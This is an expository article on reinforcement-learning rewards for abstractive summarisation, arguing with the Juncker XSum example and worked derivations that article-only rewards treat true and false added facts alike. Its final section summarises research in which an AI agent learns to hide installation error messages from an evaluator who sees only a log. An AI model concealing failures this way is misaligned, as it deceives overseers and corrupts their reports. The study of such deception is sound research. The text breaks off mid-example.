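# The limits of source-grounded rewards in summarisation: why facts absent from the article cannot be judged true or false

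## Summarisation, faithfulness and factuality

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program, called a summariser, to shorten a text while keeping its important content. Many developers train summarisers to increase a reward, which is a numerical score given to each summary. A source-grounded reward scores a summary by comparing it only with the article. This comparison can show whether the article supports a claim in the summary. A claim that the article does not support may still be true, but the comparison includes no other text that could show whether it is.

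A news story from 2015 illustrates the difficulty. On 9 September of that year Jean-Claude Juncker, then President of the European Commission (the executive body of the European Union), presented a plan to the European Parliament for sharing out asylum seekers among member states. Researchers later gave BART, a language model, the text of a BBC article on the speech, *Migrant crisis*, without its opening sentence. BART's summary began with the words "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, print extracts from the article beside the summary and point out that the article text, which refers to "Mr Juncker", gives neither his first name nor his office. Both details are correct. Euronews, in *EU's Juncker urges governments to accept refugee quota plan* (2015), described him on the day of the speech as the "European Commission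 chief".

Changing one word would make the summary begin "European Council President Jean-Claude Juncker". BART did not produce this version, and it is false, because Donald Tusk was then president of the European Council, which brings together the national leaders of the member states. The two titles are equally fluent and plausible to a reader with no knowledge of EU politics, and the extracts that Cao and colleagues print mention neither the Commission nor the Council.

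### Summarisers and rewards

Only some summarisers can make an addition of this kind. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2019), in *What is this Article about?*, distinguish between extractive and abstractive systems. An extractive system builds a summary from sentences in the article, so it could copy the sentence in which Mr Juncker addresses the Parliament but could not give him a title that the article lacks. An abstractive system writes the summary from scratch and may use words that are not in the article. This is closer to what professional editors do when they compress, merge and paraphrase, but it also allows the system to add new claims.

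BART is abstractive. Its developers first trained it on a large body of text to restore passages that they had damaged, for instance by hiding words. They or others then trained the version in the Juncker example on BBC articles paired with summaries by journalists, called reference summaries. In this second stage, the model learns to give each successive word of the reference summary a high probability, given the article. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) observe in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that this objective does not necessarily reward a model for keeping to the article. The model can still give a high probability to a summary that departs from it.

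In reinforcement learning, the summariser writes a summary, a scorer (a model or a fixed procedure) gives it a reward, and training adjusts the summariser so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. Cao and colleagues describe each action as the choice of the next word, given the article and the words produced so far, with the aim of maximising the expected total reward over the whole summary. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, call the reward function critical to the method and say that a suitable design can help a model to hallucinate less.

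Rewards based only on the source are still in use. *SUMONE* (2026), a summariser for the memory of AI agents, bases its reward on how accurately a reader of the summary can reconstruct masked blocks of the agent's history, minus a penalty for length. The history takes the place of the article, and the scorer uses no information from outside it.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is how well a summary agrees with its article, and factuality is how well it agrees with the facts of the world, wherever they are recorded. Ji and colleagues take this distinction from Maynez and colleagues. They explain that it needs stating because some researchers measure factuality against the source, which makes the two words mean the same thing.

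Researchers still use "faithfulness" and "factuality" loosely. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of large language models, includes a test in which a model must decide whether an article directly supports a summary, and describes a summary that passes as "therefore factually consistent". Under the scoring instructions in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), a summary can earn a high mark for "faithfulness" even if some of its background knowledge needs an external reference to confirm it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes several overlapping schemes of this sort in the literature and takes them as a sign that researchers are still settling their categories. A paper that reports an improvement in "factuality" may therefore have measured only agreement with the article.

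With the two definitions kept apart, a claim in a summary can fall into any of four cases.

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **The article supports the claim** | "Mr Juncker addressed the European Parliament." | "The plan covers 12,000 more asylum seekers", from an article that misprints the real figure of 120,000 (invented) |
| **The article does not support the claim** | "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" (BART's summary) | "European Council President Jean-Claude Juncker" (invented) |

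The table's rows show whether a summary is faithful to its article, and its columns show whether it is factual. The top-right case is easy to overlook, because a summariser that reproduces a misprint has done what a faithful summariser should do. In the bottom row, the summariser adds information that is not in the article, which is true in the left cell and false in the right.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

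Maynez and colleagues use "hallucination" for any part of a summary that the article does not support, whether true or false. They exclude paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the article. The term is unfortunate for correct claims, such as Juncker's title, but it is the usual one.

They then divide hallucinations by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination takes terms or concepts from the article and misrepresents what the article says about them. An extrinsic hallucination adds information that the article neither states nor implies. Their main example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative MP whose party had just chosen him to run for mayor of London. One model's summary called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". This error is intrinsic because Khan's name and the office both occur in the article, which describes Khan as Goldsmith's likely Labour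 rival and Boris Johnson as the mayor.

A second model's summary mentioned "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" and the "2016 London mayoral election". The year is correct but does not appear in the article, and there was no Conservative MP named Zac Goldwin. Maynez and colleagues class both the year and the name as extrinsic, so a single sentence contains a true addition (an extrinsic claim that is correct about the world) and a false addition (one that is incorrect). Papers usually call a true addition a "factual hallucination", although Maynez and colleagues also use that phrase for intrinsic hallucinations that turn out to be correct.

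Researchers draw the boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination in different places. Ji and colleagues call output intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it. Maynez and colleagues also class some unconfirmed output as intrinsic. One of their examples is the phrase "former London mayoral candidate", applied to Goldsmith, which the article neither confirms nor contradicts. Another concerns an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President of the United States without connecting the two. If a journalist summarises that article with the phrase "President Obama", Maynez and colleagues would count the phrase as an intrinsic hallucination even though it is true.

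The Juncker article comes close to this. The full BBC page also mentions, below its opening sentence, that the speech outlined the European Commission's priorities. A reader could guess from this that Mr Juncker belonged to the Commission, though not that he was its president, and a strict annotator might label the title "intrinsic". The extracts in Cao and colleagues omit that sentence, so they make a clearer example, with both the real title and the invented one extrinsic.

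### How XSum was built

The Juncker and Goldsmith articles both come from XSum (short for "extreme summarisation"), a dataset that Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) built from 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017 and described in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* Each BBC page opens with an introductory sentence, usually written by the article's author and labelled in the page's code. Narayan and colleagues used the label to extract this sentence as the reference summary, and kept the rest of the page as the article. Articles average 431 words and summaries 23. Ninety per cent of the pairs (204,045) are for training, and the rest are for validation and testing.

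The dataset could grow so large because the method is cheap. Earlier collections with purpose-written summaries ran to a few hundred articles, because writing each summary took time and money. The method also produces summaries that a model cannot imitate by copying. On DailyMail, another news dataset, the first four sentences of the article score 40.7 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the reference summary. On XSum, the first remaining sentence scores 16.3.

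But the opening sentence of a news article introduces people and events that later sentences assume the reader knows, and the cut removes those introductions. The BBC page on Juncker begins "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker has announced plans", and the next sentence starts "Under the proposals". Without the first sentence, "the proposals" has nothing to refer to and Juncker's office is missing. The BBC revised this page more than ten times, so the wording that went into XSum may differ a little, but two successive archived versions open this way. BART's addition restored something that a journalist had probably written and that was removed when the dataset was built.

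The example Narayan and colleagues use to present their dataset has a milder form of the same gap. Its summary reports that a light aircraft killed a man and a child when it made an emergency landing "on a beach in Portugal". The article places the beach south-west of Lisbon and never mentions Portugal. Identifying the country requires a little geography from outside the text, though most people would call this an inference and not an addition.

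Narayan and colleagues found that 36% of the distinct words in XSum's reference summaries do not occur in the article, against 17% for DailyMail. The figure counts rewording ("aircraft" for "plane", for example) as well as new facts, so it does not show how often summaries add facts. Maynez and colleagues sampled 500 articles from the XSum test set and had three trained annotators mark the unsupported words in each summary. In 73.1% of the journalists' sentences, all three annotators agreed on at least one word of extrinsic hallucination. For the four models in the study, the range was 63.3% to 71.5%, so the models added material slightly less often than the journalists whose summaries they had learned from. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true and did not check them. Studies disagree on how often the models' additions are true.

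Training on such pairs pushes a model to add information that the article lacks. When the reference includes an office or a year that is missing from the article, the model does better in training if it predicts that detail, which it can do only from memory or by guessing. Ji and colleagues identify this mismatch between source and reference as the main data-related cause of hallucination. WIKIBIO, a dataset for generating short biographies, has the same problem as XSum. It pairs the fact box of a Wikipedia page with the page's first sentence, and 62% of those sentences contain information that is not in the box.

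Cao and colleagues investigated where the added facts came from. They trained two models to use the article to fill in a name, place, date or number missing from its summary. One model learned from XSum and the other from CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries stay closer to their articles. The XSum model gave many true additions a high probability, while the CNN/DailyMail model gave them a very low one. For each true addition, they then retrieved the ten most similar articles in each training set and counted how often the added item appeared there. The additions that the XSum model favoured most strongly appeared an average of 2.19 times in XSum and 0.77 times in CNN/DailyMail. Where the XSum model had no advantage, the averages were much closer, at 2.85 and 2.46. This evidence is indirect because it relies on similarity between articles, but it suggests that models learn many of the added facts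 from XSum, as well as the tendency to add them.

The habit produces false additions as well as true ones, as the sentence about Zac Goldwin and 2016 shows, and a developer might hope to correct it with a source-grounded reward. *MaxIM* (2026), a paper on summarising text that arrives in stages, illustrates the information available for this. One of its prompts directs a language model to label each claim in a summary as entailed by the source (if the source is true, so is the claim), contradicted by it, or neutral if the source does not support it. On the extracts in Cao and colleagues, "European Commission President" and "European Council President" would both be labelled neutral. A reward based only on the article and the summary might train a model to keep the true additions and drop the false ones, or it might only make both kinds rarer or more frequent.

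## How rewards compare a summary with its article

Source-grounded rewards compare a summary with its article in one of two directions. A support reward measures how far the article supports the summary's claims, while a coverage reward measures how much of the article's content a reader could recover from the summary. Adding a fact that is not in the article lowers a support reward, because nothing in the article backs it. The addition leaves a coverage reward almost unchanged, because the article's content is as easy to recover as before.

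Suppose a scorer receives the article extracts and two versions of BART's summary, one calling Juncker "European Commission President" (true) and the other "European Council President" (false). Training on these scores can teach a model to prefer the true title only if the two versions receive different scores.

Several recent papers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to train summarisers. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), for example, applies it with a reward that combines summary length with an F1 score for topics, which falls when topics are missing or superfluous. For each input, the summariser writes a group of summaries. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each summary's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes summaries with a positive result more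 probable and those with a negative result less probable. If two summaries in the group have the same reward, training therefore treats them the same way, even if only one of them is true.

### Entailment

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) bases its reward on entailment. The starting point is a T5 language model trained to imitate XSum's reference summaries, called the anchor model. Reinforcement learning adjusts a copy of it. A separate T5 classifier scores the summaries. It takes the article and the complete summary, and outputs "1" if the article entails the summary and "0" if not.

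The reward for each token (a word or part of a word) is

r = (1 − α) · r_NLI + α · r_KL

The term r_NLI is named after "natural language inference", the research name for the entailment task. At the token that marks the end of the summary, it is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to "1". It is zero at every other token, because the classifier is designed for complete texts. The logarithm drops steeply as the probability falls, from −0.11 at 0.9 to −2.30 at 0.1 and −4.61 at 0.01.

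For each token, r_KL is the logarithm of the ratio of the anchor model's probability for that token to the new model's. If the anchor model gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the new model gives it 0.6, the term is −0.69. On average, these terms penalise the new model for moving away from the anchor (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). Roit and colleagues include the penalty because a model could otherwise raise its entailment score by copying sentences from the article or leaving out most of the detail.

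The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. Roit and colleagues trained one version with α at 0.1 and another with α at 0.2, and a general result shows how much this matters. When training maximises a reward minus a penalty of this kind, the best possible model has a simple form, as He, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove for a somewhat broader case in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*. Applied to the formula above, the result gives each summary a probability proportional to

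(anchor model's probability) × (entailment probability)^((1 − α)/α)

When α is 0.1, the exponent is 9, so halving a summary's entailment probability divides its weight by 512. When α is 0.2, the exponent is 4, and the same change divides the weight by 16. Training only approaches this ideal, but the calculation shows how heavily a small α penalises unsupported text.

If the classifier gives the two Juncker versions the same low entailment probability, the entailment term lowers the probability of both by the same factor. A summary that calls him only "Mr Juncker" becomes more likely relative to both, but the anchor model's odds between the true title and the false one do not change. Those odds may well favour the true title, because the anchor model learned from XSum. The classifier also gives a single score for the whole summary, so one unsupported title can give an otherwise accurate sentence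 a low score, and the score does not identify the words responsible.

More recent work combines several weaker scorers. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, generate two summaries of the same article that differ only slightly, such as a model's two most probable outputs. They score both with SummaC, which applies an entailment classifier to segments of the article, and with SBERTScore, which measures how similar the summary's sentences are in meaning to the article's. They keep only the pairs in which both metrics score the same summary higher and discard the other 27% to 37%, depending on the model and dataset. They then train the model on the pairs they keep with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the higher-scoring summary relative to the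 other. They had tried using the scores directly as rewards, but the models often lost existing abilities unless both the model and the metric were large.

If one summary in a pair has "European Commission President" and the other only "Mr Juncker", both metrics should usually score the second higher. The result is less predictable if one summary has the true title and the other has the false one. The article supports neither title, so the scores should be close, but a vote records only which summary scored higher, so even a tiny gap counts as a full preference. The filter removes the pair only if the two metrics happen to vote in opposite directions.

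### Questions from the summary

Some scorers use question answering to check whether the article supports the summary. As Ye and colleagues describe the method, the scorer extracts key phrases from the summary and generates a question that each phrase should answer. A model then answers the questions from the article, and the summary scores well if the model's answers agree with the phrases.

Both Juncker versions could produce the question "Which institution is Jean-Claude Juncker president of?" The expected answer is the European Commission for one and the European Council for the other. Since the article mentions neither, the question-answering model either finds no answer or returns an unsuitable phrase. If it returned "European Parliament" and the scorer counted shared words, both versions would receive the same partial credit for the word "European".

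Unlike a single entailment score, this method can show which phrase failed, but it needs several models and several steps for every summary. Ye and colleagues left it out of their training for this reason. They also lacked a suitable question generator for TL;DR, one of their two datasets, which consists of Reddit posts with short summaries.

### Questions from the article

Swapping the roles of the two texts gives a coverage reward. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) developed an early example. It hid the article's named entities, such as people, places and organisations, one at a time, turning each sentence with a gap into a question. A question-answering model then tried to fill the gap using only the summary. The scorer averaged two numbers over all the questions: the F1 overlap between the model's answer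 and the hidden name, and the probability the model gave the correct answer.

Suppose the article includes a sentence about Mr Juncker addressing the European Parliament. Hiding "European Parliament" turns that sentence into a question, which is easy to answer from a summary that mentions the Parliament. No question can have "European Commission" or "European Council" as its answer, because neither name appears in the article. Adding either name to the summary therefore doesn't directly change the reward, but it makes the summary longer, which lowers a reward with a length penalty, such as the one in *SUMONE*.

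The reward that Scialom and colleagues used in training was a mixture. They fitted a formula to human ratings of readability and relevance, and obtained

0.8576 · ROUGE-L + 2.274 · (answer probability) + 0.6413 · (answer F1)

ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the summary shares, in order, with a human reference summary. If the reference includes Juncker's title, this part of the reward can credit a summary for including it too. In some experiments, half of the training texts had no reference, and for these the reward used only the two question-answering terms. Human raters gave the best of these models 6.80 out of 10 for relevance, up from 5.82, although its training included the test articles (without their summaries). When a model was trained on ROUGE-L alone, its summaries became almost unreadable, and their readability rating fell from 7.07 to 2.14.

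Coverage rewards now appear in tasks beyond news. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) trains a model to summarise a history of interactions. The reward is how accurately a second model, given only the summary, predicts responses from the history, later responses, or both. *MaxIM* includes a lemma stating that a model can earn prediction rewards with plausible invented text if that text correlates with what the scorer has to predict. It proposes adding a reward for summaries from which the scorer can predict the recent history itself. Invented text then takes up space that real content could have filled, but the reward still does not check individual claims.

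### Language-model judges and claim-by-claim checks

A large language model can also act as the scorer. The developer writes a prompt with marking instructions, inserts the article and the summary, and uses the number in the model's reply as the reward. He and colleagues trained summarisers on TL;DR this way, with two Qwen models as judges and scores from 1 to 10. Their instructions describe coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. By their definition, an accurate summary "doesn't say things that aren't in the article". They use the same wording in a second prompt, which has the judge choose the better of two summaries.

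The accuracy rule counts against both Juncker titles. The coherence rule may favour both, since someone who reads only the summary could find a full name and office easier to follow than "Mr Juncker", and the false title is as easy to follow as the true one. A large judge model probably has some knowledge of who led the Commission in 2015, but a judge that follows the instructions would not use it, because the instructions define accuracy by the article.

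He and colleagues compared the judges' scores with existing human preferences on a sample of 1,000 test items. For TL;DR, the larger Qwen judge agreed with the human choice about 75% of the time. People chose the summary they preferred overall, so this agreement does not show how strictly the judge applies the accuracy rule.

Other rewards divide the text into pieces and check each one. *GRACE* (2026), which concerns reasoning about a given text, uses a small language model to label each reasoning step as faithful or unfaithful to that text. The fraction of steps labelled faithful is part of the reward. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) scores medical reasoning against the evidence the model cites, and penalises the model for retrieving too much. Without the penalty, a model could attach many citations to each claim to raise the chance that at least one trivially supports it.

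Applied to summaries, such a check might split each version of the Juncker summary into three claims: that Juncker announced a plan, that the plan concerns asylum seekers, and that he holds the office the summary names. The article supports two of the three, so both versions score two-thirds.

That result assumes that a claim must have support to pass. Some scorers penalise only contradictions. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, a paper on evaluating summaries, compute one of their comparison metrics as 1 minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over the summary's sentences. The extracts contradict neither title, so both versions would score close to the maximum. A developer who chooses between these rules decides whether additions lower the score, but either rule treats the true and the false title alike.

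### Entity matching

Comparing only the names in the two texts takes less computation. *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) uses the term "entity hallucination" for names in a summary that do not occur in the source. The simplest scorer extracts the named entities from both texts and calculates what share of the summary's entities also occur in the article. "European Commission" and "European Council" would both lower a summary's score if the article contained neither name.

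Katwe, Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Entity Hallucination Index*, used a score of this family to train a summariser of meeting transcripts. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025), the report on a competition that they entered, describes the index as a measure of agreement between the summary and its source. The formula in *CHI*, which has the same lead author, also uses a human reference summary:

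EHI = (e^PH + e^EF) / (e^PH + e^EF + e^NH + e^OF + e^LF)

Each of the five quantities is a fraction between 0 and 1. EF and PH, in the numerator, raise the score, and the other three lower it. EF measures the overlap between the entities of all three texts, and PH the overlap between those of the reference and the summary. PH stands for "positive hallucination", because it rewards a summary for names that are in the reference but not in the article. NH ("negative hallucination") is the share of the summary's entities that appear in neither the article nor the reference. OF is meant to capture irrelevant names taken from the article, and LF is meant to capture names missing from the summary.

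In an invented example, the article names four entities, including Juncker but not the European Commission or the European Council, and the reference names Juncker and the Commission. (The example treats "Mr Juncker" and "Jean-Claude Juncker" as the same name, although the index's string matching might not.) A summary that names Juncker and the Commission scores 0.51, one that names only Juncker scores 0.44, and one that names Juncker and the Council scores 0.40. The formula can only produce values between about 0.20 and 0.64, so these gaps are larger than they look.

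The index therefore ranks the summary with the true title first, the one with no title second and the one with the false title last, but only because the reference gives the true title. If the reference named Juncker and some other entity from the article, the summaries with the true and false titles would both score 0.42, and the one with no title would score 0.47. If the journalist had written "Council" by mistake, the summary with the false title would score highest.

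### Rewards that use a reference summary

A reward that compares the summary with a human reference is not source-grounded, because it brings in a third text. The reward in *Using Question Answering Rewards to Improve Abstractive Summarization* (Gunasekara, Feigenblat and colleagues, 2021) leaves out the article altogether. One model writes questions and answers from the generated summary, and another answers the same questions from the reference. The procedure then runs in reverse, with questions from the reference and answers from the generated summary. The reward is the average similarity between the paired answers, measured by the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, relative to their length.

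The reference for the Juncker article probably began with "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". If the question is who announced the plans, BART's summary gives the same answer and gets full marks. The false version gives "European Council President Jean-Claude Juncker". Turning "Council" into "Commission" takes seven character changes in a 49-character phrase, so the false answer still scores about 0.86. The reward distinguishes true from false only weakly here because it compares spelling. It also requires a suitable question to be generated, and Gunasekara and colleagues generated an average of only 1.4 questions per summary on XSum.

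Six specialists in language processing compared BART's summaries of 30 XSum articles from before and after this training. They judged the new summary more consistent with the article in 15 cases and the old one in one. The sample is small, and the specialists could see the reference summary while they judged, which may have made its additions look better supported than they were.

The reference contains only what one journalist chose to include. The reward therefore penalises a summary for adding facts the journalist left out, whether they are true facts from outside the article or facts the article supports well. Roit and colleagues add that reference-based rewards need reliable references, whereas an entailment reward can train a model on articles that have no summaries. They are still used where good references exist. *GenProve* (2026), on generating answers from documents, compares both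 the content of an answer and its citations with a reference answer. Cao and colleagues instead penalise only the entities that their classifier labels non-factual.

The table shows how each title would change the score, compared with a summary that uses only "Mr Juncker", if every scorer worked as intended.

| Scorer | Text compared with the summary | "European Commission President" (true) | "European Council President" (false) |
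|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Article | Lower | Lower |
| Questions from the summary | Article | Lower | Lower |
| Questions from the article | Article | No change, apart from any length penalty | No change, apart from any length penalty |
| Language-model judge with the accuracy rule | Article | Lower for accuracy, perhaps higher for coherence | Lower for accuracy, perhaps higher for coherence |
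| Claim-by-claim check that requires support | Article | Lower | Lower |
| Check that penalises only contradictions | Article | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| Entity matching, article only | Article | Lower | Lower |
| Entity Hallucination Index, 2026 formula | Article and reference | Higher if the reference has the title, otherwise lower | Lower, unless the reference has the same error |
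| Questions between summary and reference | Reference | Higher if the reference has the title and a question covers it | Lower than the true title if the reference has the true one and a question covers it |

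## Why the truth of an added fact cannot change the reward

In the table above, every scorer that compares a summary only with the article has the same entry for the true title as for the false one. This happens because of the scorer's input, so it holds for any scorer, however accurate, that receives only the article and the summary.

### Two worlds with the same article

The reward is a function R(x, y) of the article x and the summary y, so its value stays the same if neither text changes.

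In 2015, Juncker was president of the European Commission and Tusk was president of the European Council. If each man had held the other's office, a journalist could still have written the extracts that Cao and colleagues print, because the extracts mention neither office. The summary that begins "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" would then have been false instead of true, but x and y would not have changed, so the reward would be the same.

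Nothing else in the training process depends on whether an added fact is true. Reinforcement learning adjusts a summariser using the articles, the summaries it writes, their rewards and, if there is a penalty for drifting, the anchor model's probabilities. Suppose the same summariser is trained in two worlds, one where the added fact is true and one where it is false, with the same articles and the same random choices. Every reward and adjustment will be the same in both, so the finished models will be identical, even with more articles or longer training.

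This argument compares one summary across two worlds, so it does not show that two different summaries must score equally in the same world. A scorer may rate "European Commission President" slightly higher or lower than "European Council President", perhaps because one phrase was more common in its training data. But a scorer that rates "Commission" higher by some margin in world A rates it higher by the same margin in world B, where "Commission" is wrong.

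The argument also assumes the same anchor model in both worlds, which is artificial. The anchor model learned from sentences by journalists who knew who held which office. If world B were real, the BBC would have printed "European Council President Jean-Claude Juncker" many times, and the anchor model would probably favour that phrase. The summariser can therefore gain knowledge of the world from its earlier training. Holding the anchor model fixed isolates what the reward adds to that knowledge.

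### The best possible model under an entailment reward

The previous section gave a formula for the best possible model under the entailment reward of Roit and colleagues. Deriving it shows why the odds between two titles with equal scores are the same as under the anchor model.

For a complete summary y, let a(y) be its probability under the anchor model, p(y) its probability under the new model, and e(y) the entailment probability from the classifier. Over a whole summary there is one entailment term, and the penalty terms add up to a single logarithm, because the probability of a summary is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. (Roit and colleagues in fact apply the penalty as one total for the whole summary, which they found made training more stable.) The total reward is

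(1 − α) · log e(y) + α · log(a(y) / p(y))

Training tries to maximise the average of this total over the summaries that the new model writes. Dividing by α does not change which model is best. With k = (1 − α)/α, the quantity to maximise becomes the average of

log( a(y) · e(y)^k / p(y) )

Let Z be the sum of a(y) · e(y)^k over all possible summaries, and let q(y) = a(y) · e(y)^k / Z. The values of q add up to 1, so q is a probability distribution. In terms of q, the average equals

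log Z − KL(p ‖ q)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Z does not depend on the new model, and the divergence is zero if p and q are the same and positive otherwise. The average is therefore highest when p = q, that is, when

new probability = a(y) · e(y)^k / Z

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the general result that, for any reward r and penalty weight β, the best model's probabilities are proportional to a(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Setting r to log e and β to α/(1 − α) gives the formula above. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on AI agents, includes a short proof of the same result and notes that it was already known in research on control.

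To find the odds between the two titles, divide the formula for one by the formula for the other. Z cancels, which leaves

p(true) / p(false) = a(true) / a(false) × ( e(true) / e(false) )^k

If the classifier gives both versions the same entailment probability, the last factor is 1 and the new model keeps the anchor model's odds between them. Korbak and colleagues interpret the anchor model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that training uses to update that belief. Evidence that supports both versions equally does not change the odds between them.

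Changing the type of penalty would change the formula but would not add any facts. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the distribution that training aims for depends on the reward, the reference model (here the anchor), and the type and strength of the penalty. Of these, only the anchor could contain information about who led the Commission.

### A worked example

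Suppose the anchor model writes only three versions of the Juncker summary, with the probabilities in the table. The classifier gives a high entailment probability to the version with no title and an equally low probability to the other two. With α at 0.2, the exponent k is 4. All the inputs are invented for illustration.

| Version | Anchor probability | Entailment probability | Anchor × entailment⁴ | New probability |
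|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mr Juncker" (no addition) | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.19683 | 99.4% |
| "European Commission President" (true) | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.00072 | 0.36% |
| "European Council President" (false) | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.00040 | 0.20% |

In 1,000 summaries, the anchor model would write 450 true titles and 250 false ones, and the new model about four true and two false. Both kinds become rarer by the same factor, about 124, so the odds of true to false are still 1.8 to 1, and 64% of the remaining titles are true, as before. The fall in false titles, from 25% of summaries to 0.2%, therefore doesn't show that the model has learned who led the Commission, though someone who counted only the errors might conclude that it had.

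A weaker anchor penalty makes the additions even rarer. With α at 0.1, the exponent is 9 and about three summaries in a million would contain either title. The odds between the titles would still be 1.8 to 1.

The result depends on the two entailment probabilities being equal, and the exponent magnifies small differences between them. If the true title scored 0.25 and the false one 0.20, the odds with α at 0.2 would rise to about 4.4 to 1. If the scores were swapped, the false title would be more common, by about 1.4 to 1. By the two-worlds argument, nothing in the article or the summary makes an error that favours the true title more likely than one that favours the false title.

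A coverage reward that scores all three versions equally does not change their probabilities. In the general formula, exp(r/β) is then the same for each version and cancels, which leaves 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. A length penalty would make both titles rarer, but it would not change the odds between them because they have the same number of words.

Among source-grounded rewards, only coverage rewards ignore added facts. Support rewards penalise them, but they penalise a true addition as much as a false one if the article supports both to the same degree.

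### From the calculation to real training

These percentages are calculated for the optimum, and no one has measured them in a trained model. Training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, and Korbak and colleagues note that a real language model may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. The odds between two additions can therefore change during training.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out how such a drift behaves in a simplified setting, where a model chooses directly among a fixed set of outcomes and training maximises the average reward with no anchor penalty. An outcome's advantage is its reward minus the current average. If two outcomes have the same advantage A, the logarithm of the odds between them changes at the rate

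A · (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are their current probabilities. Sinha and colleagues are mainly concerned with outcomes that score above average. There A is positive, so the commoner outcome pulls further ahead, and a small initial lead can grow until the model produces almost nothing else. This could happen to the Juncker titles under a coverage reward if some other summaries left out the main news and scored worse.

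Under a support reward, both titles score below average, so A is negative. The probability of the more common title then falls faster, and the odds shrink from 1.8 to 1 towards 1 to 1 as both titles become rare. In either case, the direction of the drift depends on which title the model writes more often. Sinha and colleagues say that an anchor penalty opposes the drift and needs careful tuning.

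The sampling temperature can also change a trained model's odds of producing the true title. Roit and colleagues combined an α of 0.2 with a temperature of 0.3, which makes probable words more probable still. If the two titles differ in a single token, this temperature turns odds of 1.8 to 1 into about 7 to 1. That helps in the example because the anchor model already gave the true title a higher probability. If the odds had been 1.8 to 1 for the false title, the same setting would have produced about seven false titles for every true one.

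### What the argument assumes

The first assumption is that the scorer has no information beyond the two texts. This may not hold for a large judge model with its own knowledge, and Roit and colleagues suspect that their classifier also draws on such knowledge. If the assumption fails, worlds A and B would produce different scorers, and R would no longer be the same function in both.

The argument also assumes that the developer has not built average truth rates into the reward. Suppose the developer checks 100 added job titles and 100 added numbers, and finds that 80 of the titles and 30 of the numbers are correct. A rule that penalises only added numbers would use just the article and the summary when it runs. If it removed all the numbers, the share of true additions would rise from 55% to 80%. But the developer had to look beyond the articles to find those rates. The rule also still treats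 "Commission President" and "Council President" alike, so it changes the mix of additions without making either kind more accurate.

The argument also applies to claims that a summary repeats from the article, because the reward for repeating them is the same whether or not the article is right.

### Evaluators who see only part of the situation

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies a more general form of the problem, in which models learn from human feedback but the people giving it see only part of what happened. In one example, an AI agent must install a graphics driver and a software package called CUDA, and the evaluator sees only a log. A failed installation normally leaves an error message in the log, but the agent can choose a setting that hides it. If the log does not mention CUDA, the evaluator cannot tell whether the installation failed silently or the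 agent never attempted it. An evaluator who thinks a hidden failure unlikely will prefer this log to one with an error message, and so will teach the agent to hide errors.

The theory distinguishes the state s, which is everything that happened, from the observation O(s), which is the part the evaluator sees. Each state has a true value G(s). The evaluator has to guess at the state, and B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability that he or she gives to state s′ after seeing the observation. The resulting score is the average value under these beliefs:

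G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons from such an evaluator, standard training from human feedback favours the model with the highest average G_obs, even if another model has a higher average G. The score depends on the state only through O(s), so two states that look the same to the evaluator get the same score.

For a summary, the state consists of the article, the summary and the relevant facts of the world, while the observation is only the two texts. Worlds A and B are different states that produce the same observation. Lang also wrote a blog post about the paper, *When Your AIs Deceive You*, and a reader's comment on it makes the two-worlds argument for any two states that share an observation. The reader calls the point trivial, and Lang agrees that the difficulty would remain even if the developer knew exactly how the evaluator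 scores every observation.

The theory goes further than the two-worlds argument by describing what a model learns instead. To show the two possibilities with an invented example, suppose a true title is worth 1 to the reader of a summary, a false title −1 and no title 0. The summariser knows the office held by half of the people it writes about, and its guesses about the others are always wrong. It does best by adding a title only when it knows the office, which gives an average value of 0.5.

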